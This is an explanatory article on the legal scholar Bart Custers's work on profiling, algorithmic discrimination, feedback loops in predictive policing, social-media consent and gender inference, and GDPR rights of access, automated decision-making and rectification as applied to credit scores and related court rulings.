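# Bart Custers on AI, algorithmic decision-making and the law

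## Custers's career and his analysis of profiling

Bart Custers is professor of Law and Data Science at Leiden University in the Netherlands. He studies how companies and governments use data to judge people, and what the law can do when those judgments go wrong. He trained in applied physics as well as law. According to his Leiden University staff page, *Bart Custers*, he worked for a large consultancy firm from 2005 to 2009 and advised successive Dutch ministers of justice from 2009 to 2013. Until 2016 he ran the department for crime, law enforcement and sanctions at WODC, the justice ministry's research centre.

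By September 2016 he was head of research at eLaw, Leiden's Center for Law and Digital Technologies, and Leiden University (2016) listed him as leader of two EU projects on big data. He has held his chair since 1 July 2019, according to Leiden University's *Bart Custers appointed as the new chair Law and Data Science*, and coordinates the law faculty's part in SAILS, the university's programme on AI's societal and legal implications. He also heads eLaw, the oldest law and technology department in the Netherlands. He was its head when it turned 40 in April 2025, according to Leiden University's *Bart Custers Named Mr. of the Week*, and his staff page still listed him as head in March 2026.

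Custers has a side interest in drones. He edited *The Future of Drone Use* (2016), on the ethical and legal questions that drones raise, and his books include a Dutch-language exploratory study of unmanned aircraft.

The main European law on his subject is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018. It protects personal data, meaning any information about an identified or identifiable person (the data subject). The controller is the organisation that decides why and how to process the data, and a national data protection authority enforces the rules. A controller needs a legal ground for processing. The best known is informed consent, which a person gives freely and with knowledge of what the processing involves. Article 15 gives people a right of access to their data and, under Article 15(1)(h), to meaningful information about automated decisions. Article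 22 covers decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects. The EU's AI Act of 2024 adds duties that depend on the risk of a system's use.

### From data to a judgment about a person

Under the GDPR, profiling is the automated use of personal data to assess or predict something about a person. Custers sometimes uses the word more broadly, to include work done without much technology, such as a psychologist's profile of a serial killer. He distinguishes profiling, which ascribes characteristics to people, from data mining, which looks for patterns. In practice the two usually go together, and Custers (2013), in *Data Dilemmas in the Information Society*, divides the combined process into five steps taken from computer science.

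An organisation first collects data. It may ask people directly, often through a form they have to fill in to get a product or a discount, or it may take over a database built for another purpose. It then prepares the data, for instance by merging postcodes into regions or ages into five-year bands. The third step is mining the data. Clustering algorithms group people with similar properties, classification algorithms assign people to classes fixed in advance, and regression describes the data with a mathematical function. In the fourth step, someone decides which of the resulting statistical patterns matter. A link between eating vegetables and health may interest an insurer but be of no use to an employment agency. A selected pattern that describes a group of people is a group profile. In the fifth step, the organisation uses this profile to pick out people to approach, investigate or refuse.

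This differs from older statistics mostly in the third step. A researcher with a survey usually starts from a hypothesis about causes and tests it, whereas data-mining tools automatically generate and test hundreds or thousands of hypotheses. Only a few of the results are useful, but some of those may link a trivial fact to a sensitive one. Custers's stock example is an imaginary correlation between driving a red car and getting colon cancer. If it held, an insurer could use it without understanding it, and people who told the insurer the colour of their car would unknowingly reveal something about their health.

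A statistical pattern about a group is not yet personal data. Custers and Vrabec (2024), in *Tell me something new*, give the example that 55% of all teenagers are gamers. This statement identifies nobody, so the GDPR's rights do not apply to it. If a company applies the statistic to John, a teenager, and notes a 55% probability that he is a gamer, the information concerns an identifiable person and counts as personal data. It is inferred data, because the company derived it from other data rather than collecting it from John. Which GDPR rights John can use against it is a question of interpretation. Custers and Vrabec concede that in practice it can be hard to say when a generic model starts to apply to an individual.

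The 55% figure describes teenagers as a group. It applies to John only as a member of that group, since he either plays games or does not. Custers calls such a property non-distributive, a term he takes from the ethicist Anton Vedder. A company that treats every teenager as a gamer will misclassify 45 in every hundred.

### Reliable profiles and fair ones

Custers's doctoral dissertation, *The Power of Knowledge* (2004), is about people who are judged as members of a group. It looks at medical data, where group profiles can help epidemiologists find the causes of a disease or improve its treatment. Insurers, employers and lenders can use the same profiles to select people. The groups may be ones that nobody thinks of as groups, such as people who share a postcode or eat peanut butter. European data protection law covered the collection of personal data but not necessarily the group profiles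 derived from it, so Custers also looked to public health law, anti-discrimination law, and cryptographic techniques that make it harder to link databases or identify the people in them. John's case illustrates the same gap in the law twenty years later.

Custers distinguishes two ways a profile can fail. The profile itself may be unreliable, because the data contain errors, the sample is small or circumstances have changed since the data were collected. Or the profile may be accurate but unreliable when applied to individuals. Suppose 80% of the people in a neighbourhood are unemployed and the council writes to all of them about benefits. Even if the figure is exactly correct, one letter in five goes to someone with a job, and unemployed people in other neighbourhoods get no letter. In *Profiling and Predictions*, Custers (2021) discusses these errors as false positives and false negatives,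 and argues that the tolerable number depends on the setting. An advertiser benefits from a profile that improves its reach by a few per cent, but that standard is far too low for a terrorist profile that can mistakenly stop a passenger from boarding a plane.

Better statistics would reduce these errors, but Custers held in his early work that even a perfectly reliable group profile can lead to unjustifiable treatment. If a gene shortens the life of everyone who carries it, an insurer that turns away all carriers makes no factual mistake about any of them. Anyone who objects has to appeal to something other than accuracy, such as the idea that people should not be disadvantaged by what they could not choose.

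In his encyclopedia entry *Data Mining and Profiling*, Custers lists further harms, including stigmatisation, loss of individuality and unwanted knowledge about one's own life expectancy. Most of his later work still concentrates on discrimination and privacy. His reason in 2013 was that most countries have laws on equal treatment and privacy, while he knew of none against treating people as mere parts of a group.

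Custers argues that a society with this much data cannot do without profiling, that doctors can use it to find people at high risk of lung cancer earlier, and that decisions based on many cases may avoid the prejudices of individual officials. The last claim needs more support than he gives it. Custers himself cites research by Julia Dressel and Hany Farid on COMPAS, a tool that US courts use to estimate whether an offender will reoffend. They found that COMPAS was no more accurate or fair than people with little or no expertise in criminal justice, and that a simple formula with two inputs performed as well as COMPAS did with 137.

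### Why deleting the sensitive attribute fails

In October 2009, Custers and several computer scientists began a one-year project for the Dutch research council NWO on building legal and ethical rules into data-mining algorithms, using data from police and justice departments. They found that the algorithms still produced patterns that could discriminate, even after ethnicity, gender and nationality were removed from the data. The project continued past its end date and led to *Discrimination and Privacy in the Information Society* (2013), a book by Custers, Calders and colleagues.

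This is because other attributes stand in for the missing one. The classic case is redlining, the practice of marking neighbourhoods on a map in red and denying services there, which in effect shut out black residents of inner cities. A database can reproduce this with a postcode or another attribute that correlates with ethnicity. Custers uses the term "masking" for the use of a trivial characteristic as an indicator of a sensitive one. Masking creates a legal problem as well as a moral one, since an insurer may be free to choose where it does business but not to refuse people because of their health.

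An invented example shows how strong the effect can be. A bank has 2,000 past loan applicants, all equally creditworthy, half from a minority and half from the majority. Prejudiced loan officers approved 40% of the minority applicants and 80% of the others. In the north of the city live 900 of the minority applicants and 100 of the majority applicants, and the rest live in the south. The bank now deletes ethnicity from the data and trains a model on postcodes. Past approval rates were 44% in the north and 76% in the south, so if the model approves everyone from areas with a rate above 50%, it accepts all applicants from the south and refuses all those from the north. The approval rate falls to 10% for the minority and rises to 90% for the majority, which doubles the gap from 40 to 80 percentage points even though the model was not given ethnicity. A real model would use many more attributes,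 and the damage would depend on how closely they correlate with ethnicity and on where the bank sets its cut-off.

The algorithm in this example works correctly, which is the point of the book's third chapter, *Why Unbiased Computational Processes Can Lead to Discriminative Decision Procedures* (Calders and Žliobaitė, 2013). *Data analysis discrimination* (2015), a summary on Žliobaitė's website, attributes the discrimination to two assumptions behind most data-mining methods: that historical data are correct, and that they represent the population well. The bank's data violate the first assumption because they record prejudiced decisions as if they were sound, and police records often violate the second.

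In his opening chapter of the 2013 volume, Custers surveys the several remedies it offers, some of which are ways of finding discrimination. It is hard to prove that an employer turned down one applicant because she was pregnant, and easier to see a pattern in thousands of decisions, so Pedreschi, Ruggieri and Turini propose mining old decision records for evidence that anti-discrimination authorities could use. Other chapters describe ways to prevent discrimination. Kamiran, Calders and Pechenizkiy explain that a developer can clean the data beforehand, restrict what the algorithm may learn, or adjust the finished model. In a simple example from Verwer and Calders, women in a dataset earn less than men, so the label "high income" could start at $75,000 for women and $90,000 for men. They also describe training a separate model for each group, and a more ambitious method for estimating which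 labels the data would have contained without discrimination.

These techniques reduce accuracy somewhat, though Kamiran and his co-authors report that their models remain very accurate. The size of the reduction depends on how accuracy is measured. In the bank example, a model that treated equally creditworthy people alike would agree less often with the old loan officers, so it would look less accurate on the bank's records even though it would predict repayment better. When the historical decisions are themselves biased, part of the measured loss in accuracy is only disagreement with those decisions.

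A harder problem is that developers generally need the sensitive attribute to detect or correct for its influence, while data protection law restricts the processing of such data. In the University of Helsinki's *Algorithms can be biased if trained on biased data*, Žliobaitė advises using sensitive characteristics while building an algorithm but keeping them out of its decisions. This is a sensible compromise, but a finished model without gender as an input can even out the results for men and women only by shifting weight among features that correlate with gender. A woman whose work history looks like a typical man's may then lose out under a correction meant to help women.

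The book's legal and organisational proposals are more varied. Van der Sloot would require organisations to keep a minimum set of data, rather than collect as little as possible, because data without context mislead. Finocchiaro and Ricci defend a right to oblivion, similar to the clean digital slate that Custers later proposed. Zarsky examines transparency and warns that it can also undermine policies and generate stereotypes. The editors conclude that controls on access to data are failing because copies spread too easily, and that regulators should look harder at what organisations do with data and hold them to account afterwards. They also foresee that profiling may disadvantage new groups whose members are scattered through society, connected only by some shared attribute, and unaware that they belong together. Such groups have no political force, and neither the algorithms nor the law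 of the time could handle this problem well.

### Profiles that feed other profiles

Custers (2018), in *Profiling as Inferred data*, proposes seeing a profile as new data rather than as the end of a process. For example, a data broker can sell a credit score, the result of one analysis, as input for another. This is a form of data reuse, the use of data for a purpose or in a context other than the one they were collected for. Inferred data can fill gaps in a dataset or help to check doubtful entries. But reuse also passes on errors and biases, and Custers argues that profiling may then amplify small disturbances in a self-reinforcing loop.

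His main example is an insurance premium. An insurer uses people's incomes and also buys their credit scores, which a broker has partly calculated from the same incomes. Income therefore influences the premium twice, once directly and once through the score. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that each point of income moves the insurer's risk estimate by 0.5 and the credit score by 0.5, and each point of credit score moves the estimate by 0.4. A mistake of 10 points in someone's income then shifts the estimate by 5 directly and by 2 more through the score. Whether this counts as amplification depends on how the insurer chose its weights. If it fitted both together to past claims, the direct weight may be lower because the credit score already contains part of the information, and the total effect need not be larger than it would be without the score. The more predictable harm is that the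 mistake persists, because the credit score will still reflect it even after the customer gets the insurer to correct the income figure.

An argument like this can show how harm can arise but not how often it does, and the five-page 2018 essay contains no measurements. Custers describes even its estimate that each European appears in several hundred or several thousand databases as reasonable to assume. The mechanism is precise enough to test with arithmetic, though, and the best example to test is one he has used since 2013. If police watch mainly neighbourhoods with ethnic minorities, their databases fill up with people from those minorities, and anyone analysing the databases will then "discover" that these people commit more crime. Custers calls this a self-fulfilling prophecy and adds that some analytical tools may amplify the pattern.

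For example, two districts might each have 500 offences per year. Police send 150 patrols to the first and 50 to the second, and each patrol records one offence. The records therefore show three times as many offences in the first district, only because police patrol it three times as heavily. If the police chief divides next year's 200 patrols in proportion to these records, the split will be the same, and so will the new records. The ratio stays at 3:1 for as long as the chief keeps to this rule. The bias is entrenched, because the police cannot learn from the records that the districts have equal numbers of offences, but it does not grow.

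The bias grows if the chief tilts the patrols further towards the apparent hot spot. If patrols are allocated in proportion to the square of the recorded numbers, the split is 9:1, or 180 patrols against 20, and the year after that about 198 against 2. The bias fades if residents also report 50 offences in each district that the patrols would have missed. Proportional allocation then brings the recorded ratio down to 2:1 in the first year and to about 1.6:1 in the second. So the loop entrenches a bias when the records depend entirely on the patrols and the patrols follow the records at least proportionally, and it amplifies the bias only when they follow more than proportionally. Custers writes that profiling "may" amplify bias, and the "may" is important because the effect of a particular police force's system depends on its allocation rule and where its records come from.

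Some loops run the opposite way, as Custers shows with another imaginary case. Border police learn that drug traffickers wear white tennis socks under their suits. If the profile is accurate, the people who fit it are soon in prison and no longer turn up at the border, so the profile stops working. Terrorists who know that a profile includes beards can shave theirs off. He observes that many organisations concentrate on building profiles and pay little attention to updating them, and suggests that profiles should carry an expiry date. That would help at the border but not in the two districts, where new records from the same patrols would only repeat the old ratio. The police there would have to send some patrols out without looking at the records first.

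## Surveys and interviews on consent, inference and access

Much of Custers's analysis of profiling uses invented examples, such as the red car and the white tennis socks. He has also used survey data to study whether social media users know what they are agreeing to, how often a platform's inferences about them are wrong, and what people get when they ask a company to explain an automated decision.

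### What social media users agree to

The earliest data came from CONSENT, an EU-funded project on the role of consent online. The University of Malta drew up a 75-item online questionnaire, which the project's 19 partners translated and distributed through mailing lists, newspapers and Facebook. Between July and December 2011, 8,621 people from 26 countries answered at least part of it. Many of the partners were universities, and the sample reflects this. The average respondent was 30 years old, 45% were students and two-thirds had tertiary education. Custers, van der Hof and colleagues (2013) acknowledge in *Informed Consent in Social Media Use* that the sample does not represent the EU population and is probably closer to experienced internet users.

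They compared the answers with 17 criteria for informed consent, then checked which of the criteria EU law contained. Some criteria concern the person, such as whether she is an adult, and how she consents, such as whether she did so freely and recently enough. Others concern the information she gets and whether she can understand it.

Just over half of the respondents never or rarely read the privacy statement when signing up to a new site. Among those who never did, 56% found the statements too long, while only 9% found them too difficult and 7% did not care. Of those who did read them, 64% believed they understood all or most of the text. Nobody tested this belief, and many of the project's interviewees complained about the language. An EU-wide Eurobarometer poll had found that 58% of internet users usually read privacy statements, which is hard to reconcile with these answers. The two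 polls used different samples and questions, so neither percentage is strong evidence by itself.

The EU's 1995 Data Protection Directive, then in force, required consent to be free, specific and informed, but it set no minimum age and did not require controllers to make the information understandable or easy to find. The European Commission's 2012 proposal for the GDPR added both of these requirements and required parental consent for children under 13. Neither text obliged controllers to keep consent up to date, and Custers and his co-authors suggested that consent should expire after a few years.

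In a 2014 follow-up, *Privacy Expectations of Social Media Users*, Custers, van der Hof and Schermer used the same survey to judge the privacy policies of eight sites, including Facebook, YouTube, Wikipedia and the Dutch network Hyves. All eight operators stated which data they collected, for what purposes, and who was responsible, but only four addressed users' rights. The authors conclude that the policies largely match what users find important, and that clarity about rights is the main exception.

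That match is weaker than it sounds. Custers and colleagues recorded only whether a policy mentioned a topic, so a site that admitted to having no security measures would still get a "yes" for security. They also didn't ask respondents how important each criterion was to them, but inferred it from other answers. For example, 75% at least sometimes looked out for tick boxes and similar controls, which the authors took as a sign that users may value written consent. The evidence on rights is mixed. The authors list clear information about rights as important to users, but write elsewhere in the article that users do not care much about the rights they can exercise.

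The finding about length is more solid. Facebook's policy ran to 9,500 words, which the authors estimated would take more than an hour to read. At 240 words a minute, it would take about 40 minutes, still far more than the one to five minutes that users in another study were willing to spend. An operator can therefore cover every topic the law requires while its users know almost nothing about what they accepted.

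Custers and colleagues had reached a similar conclusion in 2013, drawing on the American legal scholar Daniel Solove. People do not read privacy policies. Those who do read them do not understand them, those who understand them often lack the background to decide, and those who can decide may not be offered the choice they want. Custers and his colleagues still wanted to keep consent and improve it with summaries, layered information and trial readings by ordinary users. These measures would help with the earlier problems but not the last, because even a user who understands a policy perfectly can only accept or reject it.

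Users also cannot foresee everything a company will work out from their data. Of the respondents who knew that sites use profile information, 79% knew that sites used it to tailor advertising, but only 54% knew that a site could sell data about their behaviour, without their names, to other companies.

### Gender inference on Twitter

Twitter infers users' gender from their profile and activity if they do not state it, and uses it for advertising and personalisation. For *A little bird told me your gender* (2021), Fosch-Villaronga, Poulsen and colleagues, including Custers, asked users in May 2020 to look up the gender listed in their settings and report whether it was correct. The survey ran for four days and received 109 responses.

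Twitter inferred the wrong gender for 21 respondents (19%). It misclassified 2 of the 25 straight men (8%), 6 of the 37 straight women (16%) and 6 of the 24 gay men (25%). Neither of its two gender categories fit the non-binary respondents, who number three in the paper's text and four in its table.

The researchers expected Twitter to classify gay men as women more often than straight men, and they write that their data confirmed this, but the numbers are hardly large enough to do so. If the eight errors among these 49 men fell at random, six or more would fall on gay men about 11% of the time. The researchers also recruited respondents through their own Twitter networks, and 61% of respondents did not know whether they had ever told Twitter their gender. The 19% error rate may be too low, because it includes people whose gender Twitter did not have to infer because they had entered it themselves.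 Without the 16 people who remembered doing so, the error rate is 20 out of 93, or 22%.

A much larger survey broadly supports this. *User perceptions of misgendering algorithms* (Fosch-Villaronga, Mut-Piña and colleagues, again including Custers, 2025) analysed answers from 1,523 users of X (formerly Twitter), recruited in November 2023 through Prolific, an online panel. X misclassified women and LGBTQ+ users disproportionately often, and the users it had misclassified were more averse to its gender policies. Because everyone answered only once, the survey cannot establish whether misclassification caused the aversion. Users needed five steps and a password to see their inferred gender on a computer, and the researchers found no way to see it in the mobile app.

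Advertisers can tolerate such errors more easily than the people concerned. Drawing on earlier research, Fosch-Villaronga and colleagues argue that misgendering can damage self-esteem and make people feel rejected, especially those whose gender others already question. Their pilot survey did not ask about these effects, and they suggest interviews to study them. They also point to a legal gap. Many laws forbid gender discrimination, but Article 9 GDPR does not include gender among the sensitive data it protects more strictly. They propose that Twitter ask users their gender directly and, if users decline to answer, infer nothing without their consent.

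Correcting the entry is also only a partial solution. Fosch-Villaronga and colleagues note that a user may have to tell the platform more about her gender to prove the inference wrong. She also has to know that an inference exists before she can correct it, and the right of access is meant to let her find out.

### What people get when they ask

Article 15(1)(h) GDPR gives people a right to information about the significance and envisaged consequences of an automated decision, and to "meaningful information about the logic involved". In *The right of access in automated decision-making*, Custers and Heijne (2022) tried to establish what this phrase requires and whether people receive the information.

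"Meaningful" can mean either understandable or important. The French and Dutch versions of the GDPR use words for "useful" (*utiles* and *nuttige*). Custers and Heijne follow the legal scholars Selbst and Powles in treating information as meaningful if it helps a person without technical training to exercise her other rights. Information about consequences helps her decide whether to act, and information about the logic helps her decide how, for example by objecting, having data erased or moving to another company.

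Handing over source code fails this test because most people cannot read it. Announcing that the company uses machine learning also fails, because it raises more questions than it settles. Custers and Heijne compare the explanation people need to what a patient needs to know about a painkiller, which is its purpose, use and side effects rather than its chemical formula. They consider self-learning systems the hardest to explain, since the same input may produce a different output later. But that reason applies only to systems that keep learning while in use. A model that no longer changes gives the same output for the same input, and it can still be too complex for its own developers to explain. Custers and Heijne also argue that the right can extend to partly automated decisions, depending on how one reads "solely" in Article 22.

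To find out about practice, they sent a questionnaire of 14 questions to the data protection authorities of the 27 EU members, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway. Twenty-one of the 30 authorities replied. They filled gaps with desk research and by interviewing seven experts from privacy organisations, two each in France, Germany and the Netherlands and one in Ireland. The research ran from December 2020 to July 2021.

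Custers and several colleagues had already compared eight EU countries for the book *EU Personal Data Protection in Policy and Practice* (2019). The larger survey found that much still varies between countries under a single regulation. In Spain, a controller satisfies the right of access by giving people a secure login with permanent access to all their data. Ireland exempts journalism and academic work where compliance would be incompatible with their purposes. Hungary gives trade secrets absolute protection, so they prevail over an access request. No country had specific guidance on Article 15(1)(h), and only the Netherlands and Germany had any case law on access to information about automated decisions.

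The central result compares the authorities' answers to two questions. Custers and Heijne asked them which types of information controllers generally provide in such cases, and which types are essential for the information to be meaningful. The numbers of authorities in the table are calculated from the published percentages.

| Type of information | Controllers provide it | Authorities call it essential |
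|---|---|---|
| Login details for direct access | 60% (6 of 10) | 44% (7 of 16) |
| Data collected from the person | 100% (12 of 12) | 88% (14 of 16) |
| Data obtained elsewhere | 64% (7 of 11) | 81% (13 of 16) |
| Inferred data | 67% (8 of 12) | 81% (13 of 16) |
| Categories or profiles assigned to the person | 58% (7 of 12) | 88% (14 of 16) |
| Description of how the algorithm works | 30% (3 of 10) | 69% (11 of 16) |
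| Code | 0% (0 of 10) | 6% (1 of 16) |

People mostly get back information they already know, such as the address they typed in. They are less likely to get the profile a company has assigned them or an explanation of how its algorithm works, although these matter more for deciding whether to object. The seven experts agreed that everything between the first and last rows of the table was important. Five of the 16 authorities did not consider a description of the algorithm essential, even though the GDPR expressly requires information about its logic.

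The percentages are less precise than they look, because only 10 to 12 authorities answered each part of the question on practice, and they may not all be among the 16 that answered the other question. If the ten that reported on algorithms answered both questions, at least five of them called a description essential, while three said that controllers provide one. On the same assumption, the figures for categories or profiles are at least ten of twelve and seven of twelve. The gap could therefore be as small as two authorities for algorithms and three for categories or profiles.

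The authorities also gave only their impressions, and nobody audited the replies that controllers send out. Only two authorities mentioned any complaint about Article 15(1)(h), and the Maltese case dated from before the GDPR. In the Spanish case, a payment company had refused a man a credit card and failed to tell him that an automated system was involved or how it worked, and the authority ordered a complete answer. Custers and Heijne acknowledge that people who give up after a refusal rarely tell the authority. Satisfied people have no reason to complain either, so the authorities' impressions could be too favourable or too negative.

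Even fewer authorities, eight or nine, answered the question about consequences. One of eight said that controllers list pros and cons, two of nine that they present scenarios, and two of eight that they quantify the significance. Custers and Heijne conclude that controllers rarely or never give information about consequences. But four of eight said that controllers tailor this information to the individual, which does not fit that conclusion. Some of the authorities that skipped the question had not understood it.

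Ten of the 21 authorities reported that controllers invoke trade secrets or intellectual property when people complain about access. Four had not seen this in their complaints, six had no information, and Liechtenstein had received no complaints. The authors did not ask how often this happens. In Bulgaria it is rare, and in Germany it generally happens only when the algorithm or the details of a scoring formula are at issue. The French authority had seen companies cite trade secrets without explaining what access would reveal, and it insists that they give reasons. According to the GDPR's explanatory text, controllers may limit an answer to protect trade secrets but should not refuse all information.

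Custers and Heijne propose a "comply or explain" rule, under which a controller that withholds information must tell the person what it is withholding and why. They conclude that the right of access "does not function adequately in practice". The survey is good evidence that many regulators believe this, but measuring how well the right works would require sending access requests to a sample of companies and checking the replies against what those companies actually do.

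### The Court of Justice on explanations and trade secrets

On 27 February 2025 the EU's Court of Justice interpreted the same provision in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22). A mobile operator had refused a customer, known as CK, a phone contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. According to AlgoSoc (2024), a Dutch research programme, the little information CK obtained suggested a fairly good credit rating, which made the refusal more puzzling. Dun & Bradstreet withheld the rest under an Austrian rule that excluded access where it would compromise a trade secret.

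According to the law firm Covington's summary, the ruling requires a controller to explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data, including which data it used and how. The explanation must be concise and intelligible, so neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough. For profiling, it may be enough to explain how different data would have changed the result.

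The Court agrees with Custers and Heijne about code because, like them, it thinks most people could not use it. The Court also interprets "meaningful" in light of the rights the information is meant to serve. But it is more demanding about the individual decision. Custers and Heijne had written that no single, clearly labelled provision of the GDPR contains a right to explanation, and they expected information about the logic to be mainly an understandable description of the technology. Radtke, in *Right to explanation*, reads the ruling as settling that such a right exists and covers the specific decision. A general description of a scoring system could therefore count as a "yes" in the 2022 survey and still fall short of what the Court now requires.

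The Court also changed who decides about trade secrets. Custers and Heijne had found that access depended heavily on the controller's willingness to cooperate, and their "comply or explain" rule would have left the first decision with the controller. Under the ruling, a controller that claims a trade secret must submit the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests in each case. National law may not settle the outcome in advance, which rules out Austria's exclusion. Hungary's absolute protection looks vulnerable for the same reason, at least where it blocks access to personal data. Radtke adds that if the authority or court needs the algorithm to check an explanation, it can examine the algorithm without showing it to the other side.

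A short explanation is hard to verify. In an opinion before the ruling, the Court's Advocate General wanted people to be able to check objectively that the stated method leads to the stated result. AlgoSoc doubted that an explanation of a complex algorithm could meet this standard and also be easy to understand. Explaining how different data would have changed the result avoids some of this difficulty. An applicant who learns that she would have got the contract with one missed payment instead of three can check her payment record and dispute any error without seeing the formula.

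But several changes would usually have led to a different result, and the company chooses which to mention. In the bank example, it could truthfully tell a refused applicant that a higher income would have helped, without mentioning that an address in the south of the city would have been enough. She would learn that the bank had used her postcode, but not that it had been decisive. An authority or court with access to the model could change the postcode and see whether the result changes.

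## Legal analysis of automated decisions, criminal justice and the AI Act

An explanation is of little use to a refused applicant unless she can act on it. She might argue that a computer should not have made the decision. Article 22 GDPR supports this argument if the decision was based solely on automated processing and had legal or similarly significant effects, as a refusal of credit usually does.

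### When a decision is "solely" automated

The scope of Article 22 depends heavily on how the word "solely" is read. Custers and Heijne observed in 2022 that, except with very advanced AI, a person is usually involved at some point in processing the data or making the decision. On a very strict reading, any such involvement takes the decision outside Article 22, which would then be "very rarely applicable". On that reading, a bank could avoid the article by having an employee click "approve".

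Europe's data protection authorities had already rejected this reading in joint guidelines, under which human involvement counts only if it is meaningful. Custers and Heijne cite a 2021 case about the taxi app Ola in which an Amsterdam court took the same view. This requirement deals with the employee who only clicks, but not with two companies that split the work. A credit agency can say that it only calculates scores, while the bank can say that its own staff decide.

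The EU's Court of Justice addressed this situation in December 2023 in *SCHUFA Holding* (C-634/21), a case about a German credit agency whose score had led a lender to refuse a loan. The Court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Having a bank employee sign off on the loan decision therefore no longer keeps such a score out of Article 22. Lenders can still dispute what "strongly" means, for instance when staff weigh the score against a customer's savings and employment history.

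Custers and Vrabec add that *SCHUFA* settled an older dispute by treating Article 22 as a prohibition that protects people by default, rather than a right they must invoke. The prohibition has exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by legislation or based on the person's explicit consent. They also warn that stopping one automated decision does not fix a biased model, which the company can keep using on everyone else.

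In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewording Article 22 as part of its digital omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital law. Under the proposal, a company could rely on the contract exception even if a person could have made the same decision. The proposed text keeps the word "solely", so the dispute over human involvement would continue.

### A credit score under the GDPR

Article 22 is one of several rights that might help someone with a bad credit score. Custers and Vrabec asked whether each of these rights covers data that a company has produced itself. Their answers, shortened here, are based mainly on the wording of the articles.

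| Right | Data from the person or a third party | Inferred data | Categories and profiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information (Articles 12–14) | Yes | Ambiguous | Partially |
| Access (Article 15) | Yes | Partially | Partially |
| Rectification (Article 16) | Yes | No | No |
| Erasure (Article 17) | Yes | Yes | No |
| Restriction of processing (Article 18) | Yes | Only after an objection | Only after an objection |
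| Portability (Article 20) | Yes | Likely no | No |
| Objection and automated decisions (Articles 21–22) | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Suppose a credit agency knows a woman's income, which she supplied, and her payment history, which it bought from a phone company. It calculates a 30% risk that she will default on a loan and puts her in the category "high risk". The percentage is inferred data and the category is a profile.

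She can probably get access to the percentage. The GDPR's explanatory text gives medical diagnoses as an example of data people can access, even though doctors produce them. Custers and Vrabec are less optimistic about access to her category. They read Article 15(1)(h) as offering clues about the kinds of categories a company uses, but no right to know her own. This seems too cautious, because a category assigned to a named woman is personal data by their own definition, and Article 15 entitles her to a copy of her personal data unless an exception applies. *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* has since strengthened her position.

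A borrower can have her income or payment history corrected if it is wrong, but a credit agency's prediction that she has a 30% risk of default is harder to dispute. Even if she repays the loan, the agency can reply that 70 in every 100 people with her score do the same. Custers and Vrabec give the example of a patient with a predicted 75% risk of cancer within five years, who cannot assess the prediction even after the five years have passed. Someone with data on many customers could test such a figure. If only 10% of the people with a 30% score default, the agency is overestimating their risk. But the borrower has no right to see other customers' data. She could add a statement to her file, but companies usually store such statements separately from the data they analyse, so it probably wouldn't change her next score.

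Erasure looks more promising, because she can demand that the agency delete the score if she has withdrawn the consent it relied on, or if her interests outweigh the agency's. But if the agency keeps her income and payment history, it can calculate the same score again. In an example from Custers and Vrabec, a municipality deletes a resident's data by hand, and the nightly update from a central government database restores them. An agency that has already sold the score only has to tell the buyers about her request, unless that would take disproportionate effort. Removing one customer from the training data also hardly changes the model.

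She cannot use the right to portability to take the score to another lender, because Article 20 covers only data that she provided. The table's "yes" for data from third parties is doubtful for the same reason, since it is hard to argue that she provided a payment history that the agency bought from a phone company.

Her right to object depends on what the agency does with the score. If it uses the score to target her with advertising, it must stop when she objects. If it sells the score to lenders, she can object only where the agency relies on the public interest or its own legitimate interests, and it may continue if it shows that those interests are strong enough.

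Custers and Vrabec consider this textual reading the most plausible from a legalistic perspective, but they think courts should also consider the purpose of these rights, which is to give people control over their data. A right that mostly covers what people told the company themselves gives them little control over what the company concludes about them. They also answer some of the companies' likely objections. A company that can retrieve a score to make a decision can also retrieve it for the customer, and it can describe its method in general terms without revealing trade secrets.

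The argument from purpose is stronger for some articles than for others. Article 16 applies to "inaccurate personal data", which in its ordinary meaning can include a score. Article 20 applies only to data that a person has provided, so a court would have to depart from its wording to extend it to scores.

### Proving that a prediction is wrong

Nine months later, Custers took a firmer position on rectification. Häuselmann and Custers (2024) argue in *The Right to Rectification and Inferred Personal Data* that Article 16 covers all personal data, including credit scores. They rely on its wording as well as its purpose, so their argument contradicts the "no" in the earlier table rather than just adding a purposive reading to it.

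They reject the view of the Court's Advocate General in *SCHUFA*, who wrote of correcting the data that go into a score but not the score itself. They say the Court "rightly did not follow" him, but they acknowledge in a footnote that the Court did not deal with rectification at all, so its judgment is weak support for either view.

Two older rulings are harder to reconcile with Häuselmann and Custers's position. In *Nowak* (2017), the Court said that an exam candidate cannot use rectification to change wrong answers, and in *YS* (2014) it did not let an immigration applicant correct an official's legal analysis. They treat both rulings as justified exceptions. Accuracy depends on the purpose of the data, and a candidate's mistakes are an accurate record of what he knew. They argue that if Article 16 covers a human's assessment of someone, it must also cover a machine's.

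Even if they are right, the woman with the 30% score still has to prove that the score is wrong. Häuselmann and Custers conclude from the case law that she needs objectively verifiable evidence that her replacement figure is accurate. Such evidence is easy to provide for a date of birth but impossible for most predictions, and for emotions, since software may classify someone's face as angry when she says she was calm. People often do not know what a company has inferred about them either. In practice, the two articles lead to much the same result, because the woman either has no right to correct her score or has one she cannot use.

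The standard of proof may be less strict than Häuselmann and Custers suggest. They took it largely from cases about ethnicity, a date of birth and a date of deregistration from a school, and they acknowledge that predictions may differ. *Deldits* (C-247/23), a case about a refugee's gender in a Hungarian register, was still pending when they wrote. In March 2025 the Court held that an authority may ask only for evidence that it can reasonably require, which does not include proof of surgery. By analogy, a customer might only have to show that the agency used a wrong input or misapplied its own method. That would still leave open whether a "correct" score is one properly calculated from accurate data or one that assesses the person fairly, a question Häuselmann and Custers raise but do not answer.

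### AI in crime and criminal investigation

The GDPR mostly does not apply to the police when they investigate crime, because a separate EU directive covers them. Custers discusses police use of AI in *Law and Artificial Intelligence* (2022), a book he edited with Fosch-Villaronga for readers without a technical background. His own chapter, *AI in Criminal Law* (2022), begins with criminals' use of AI.

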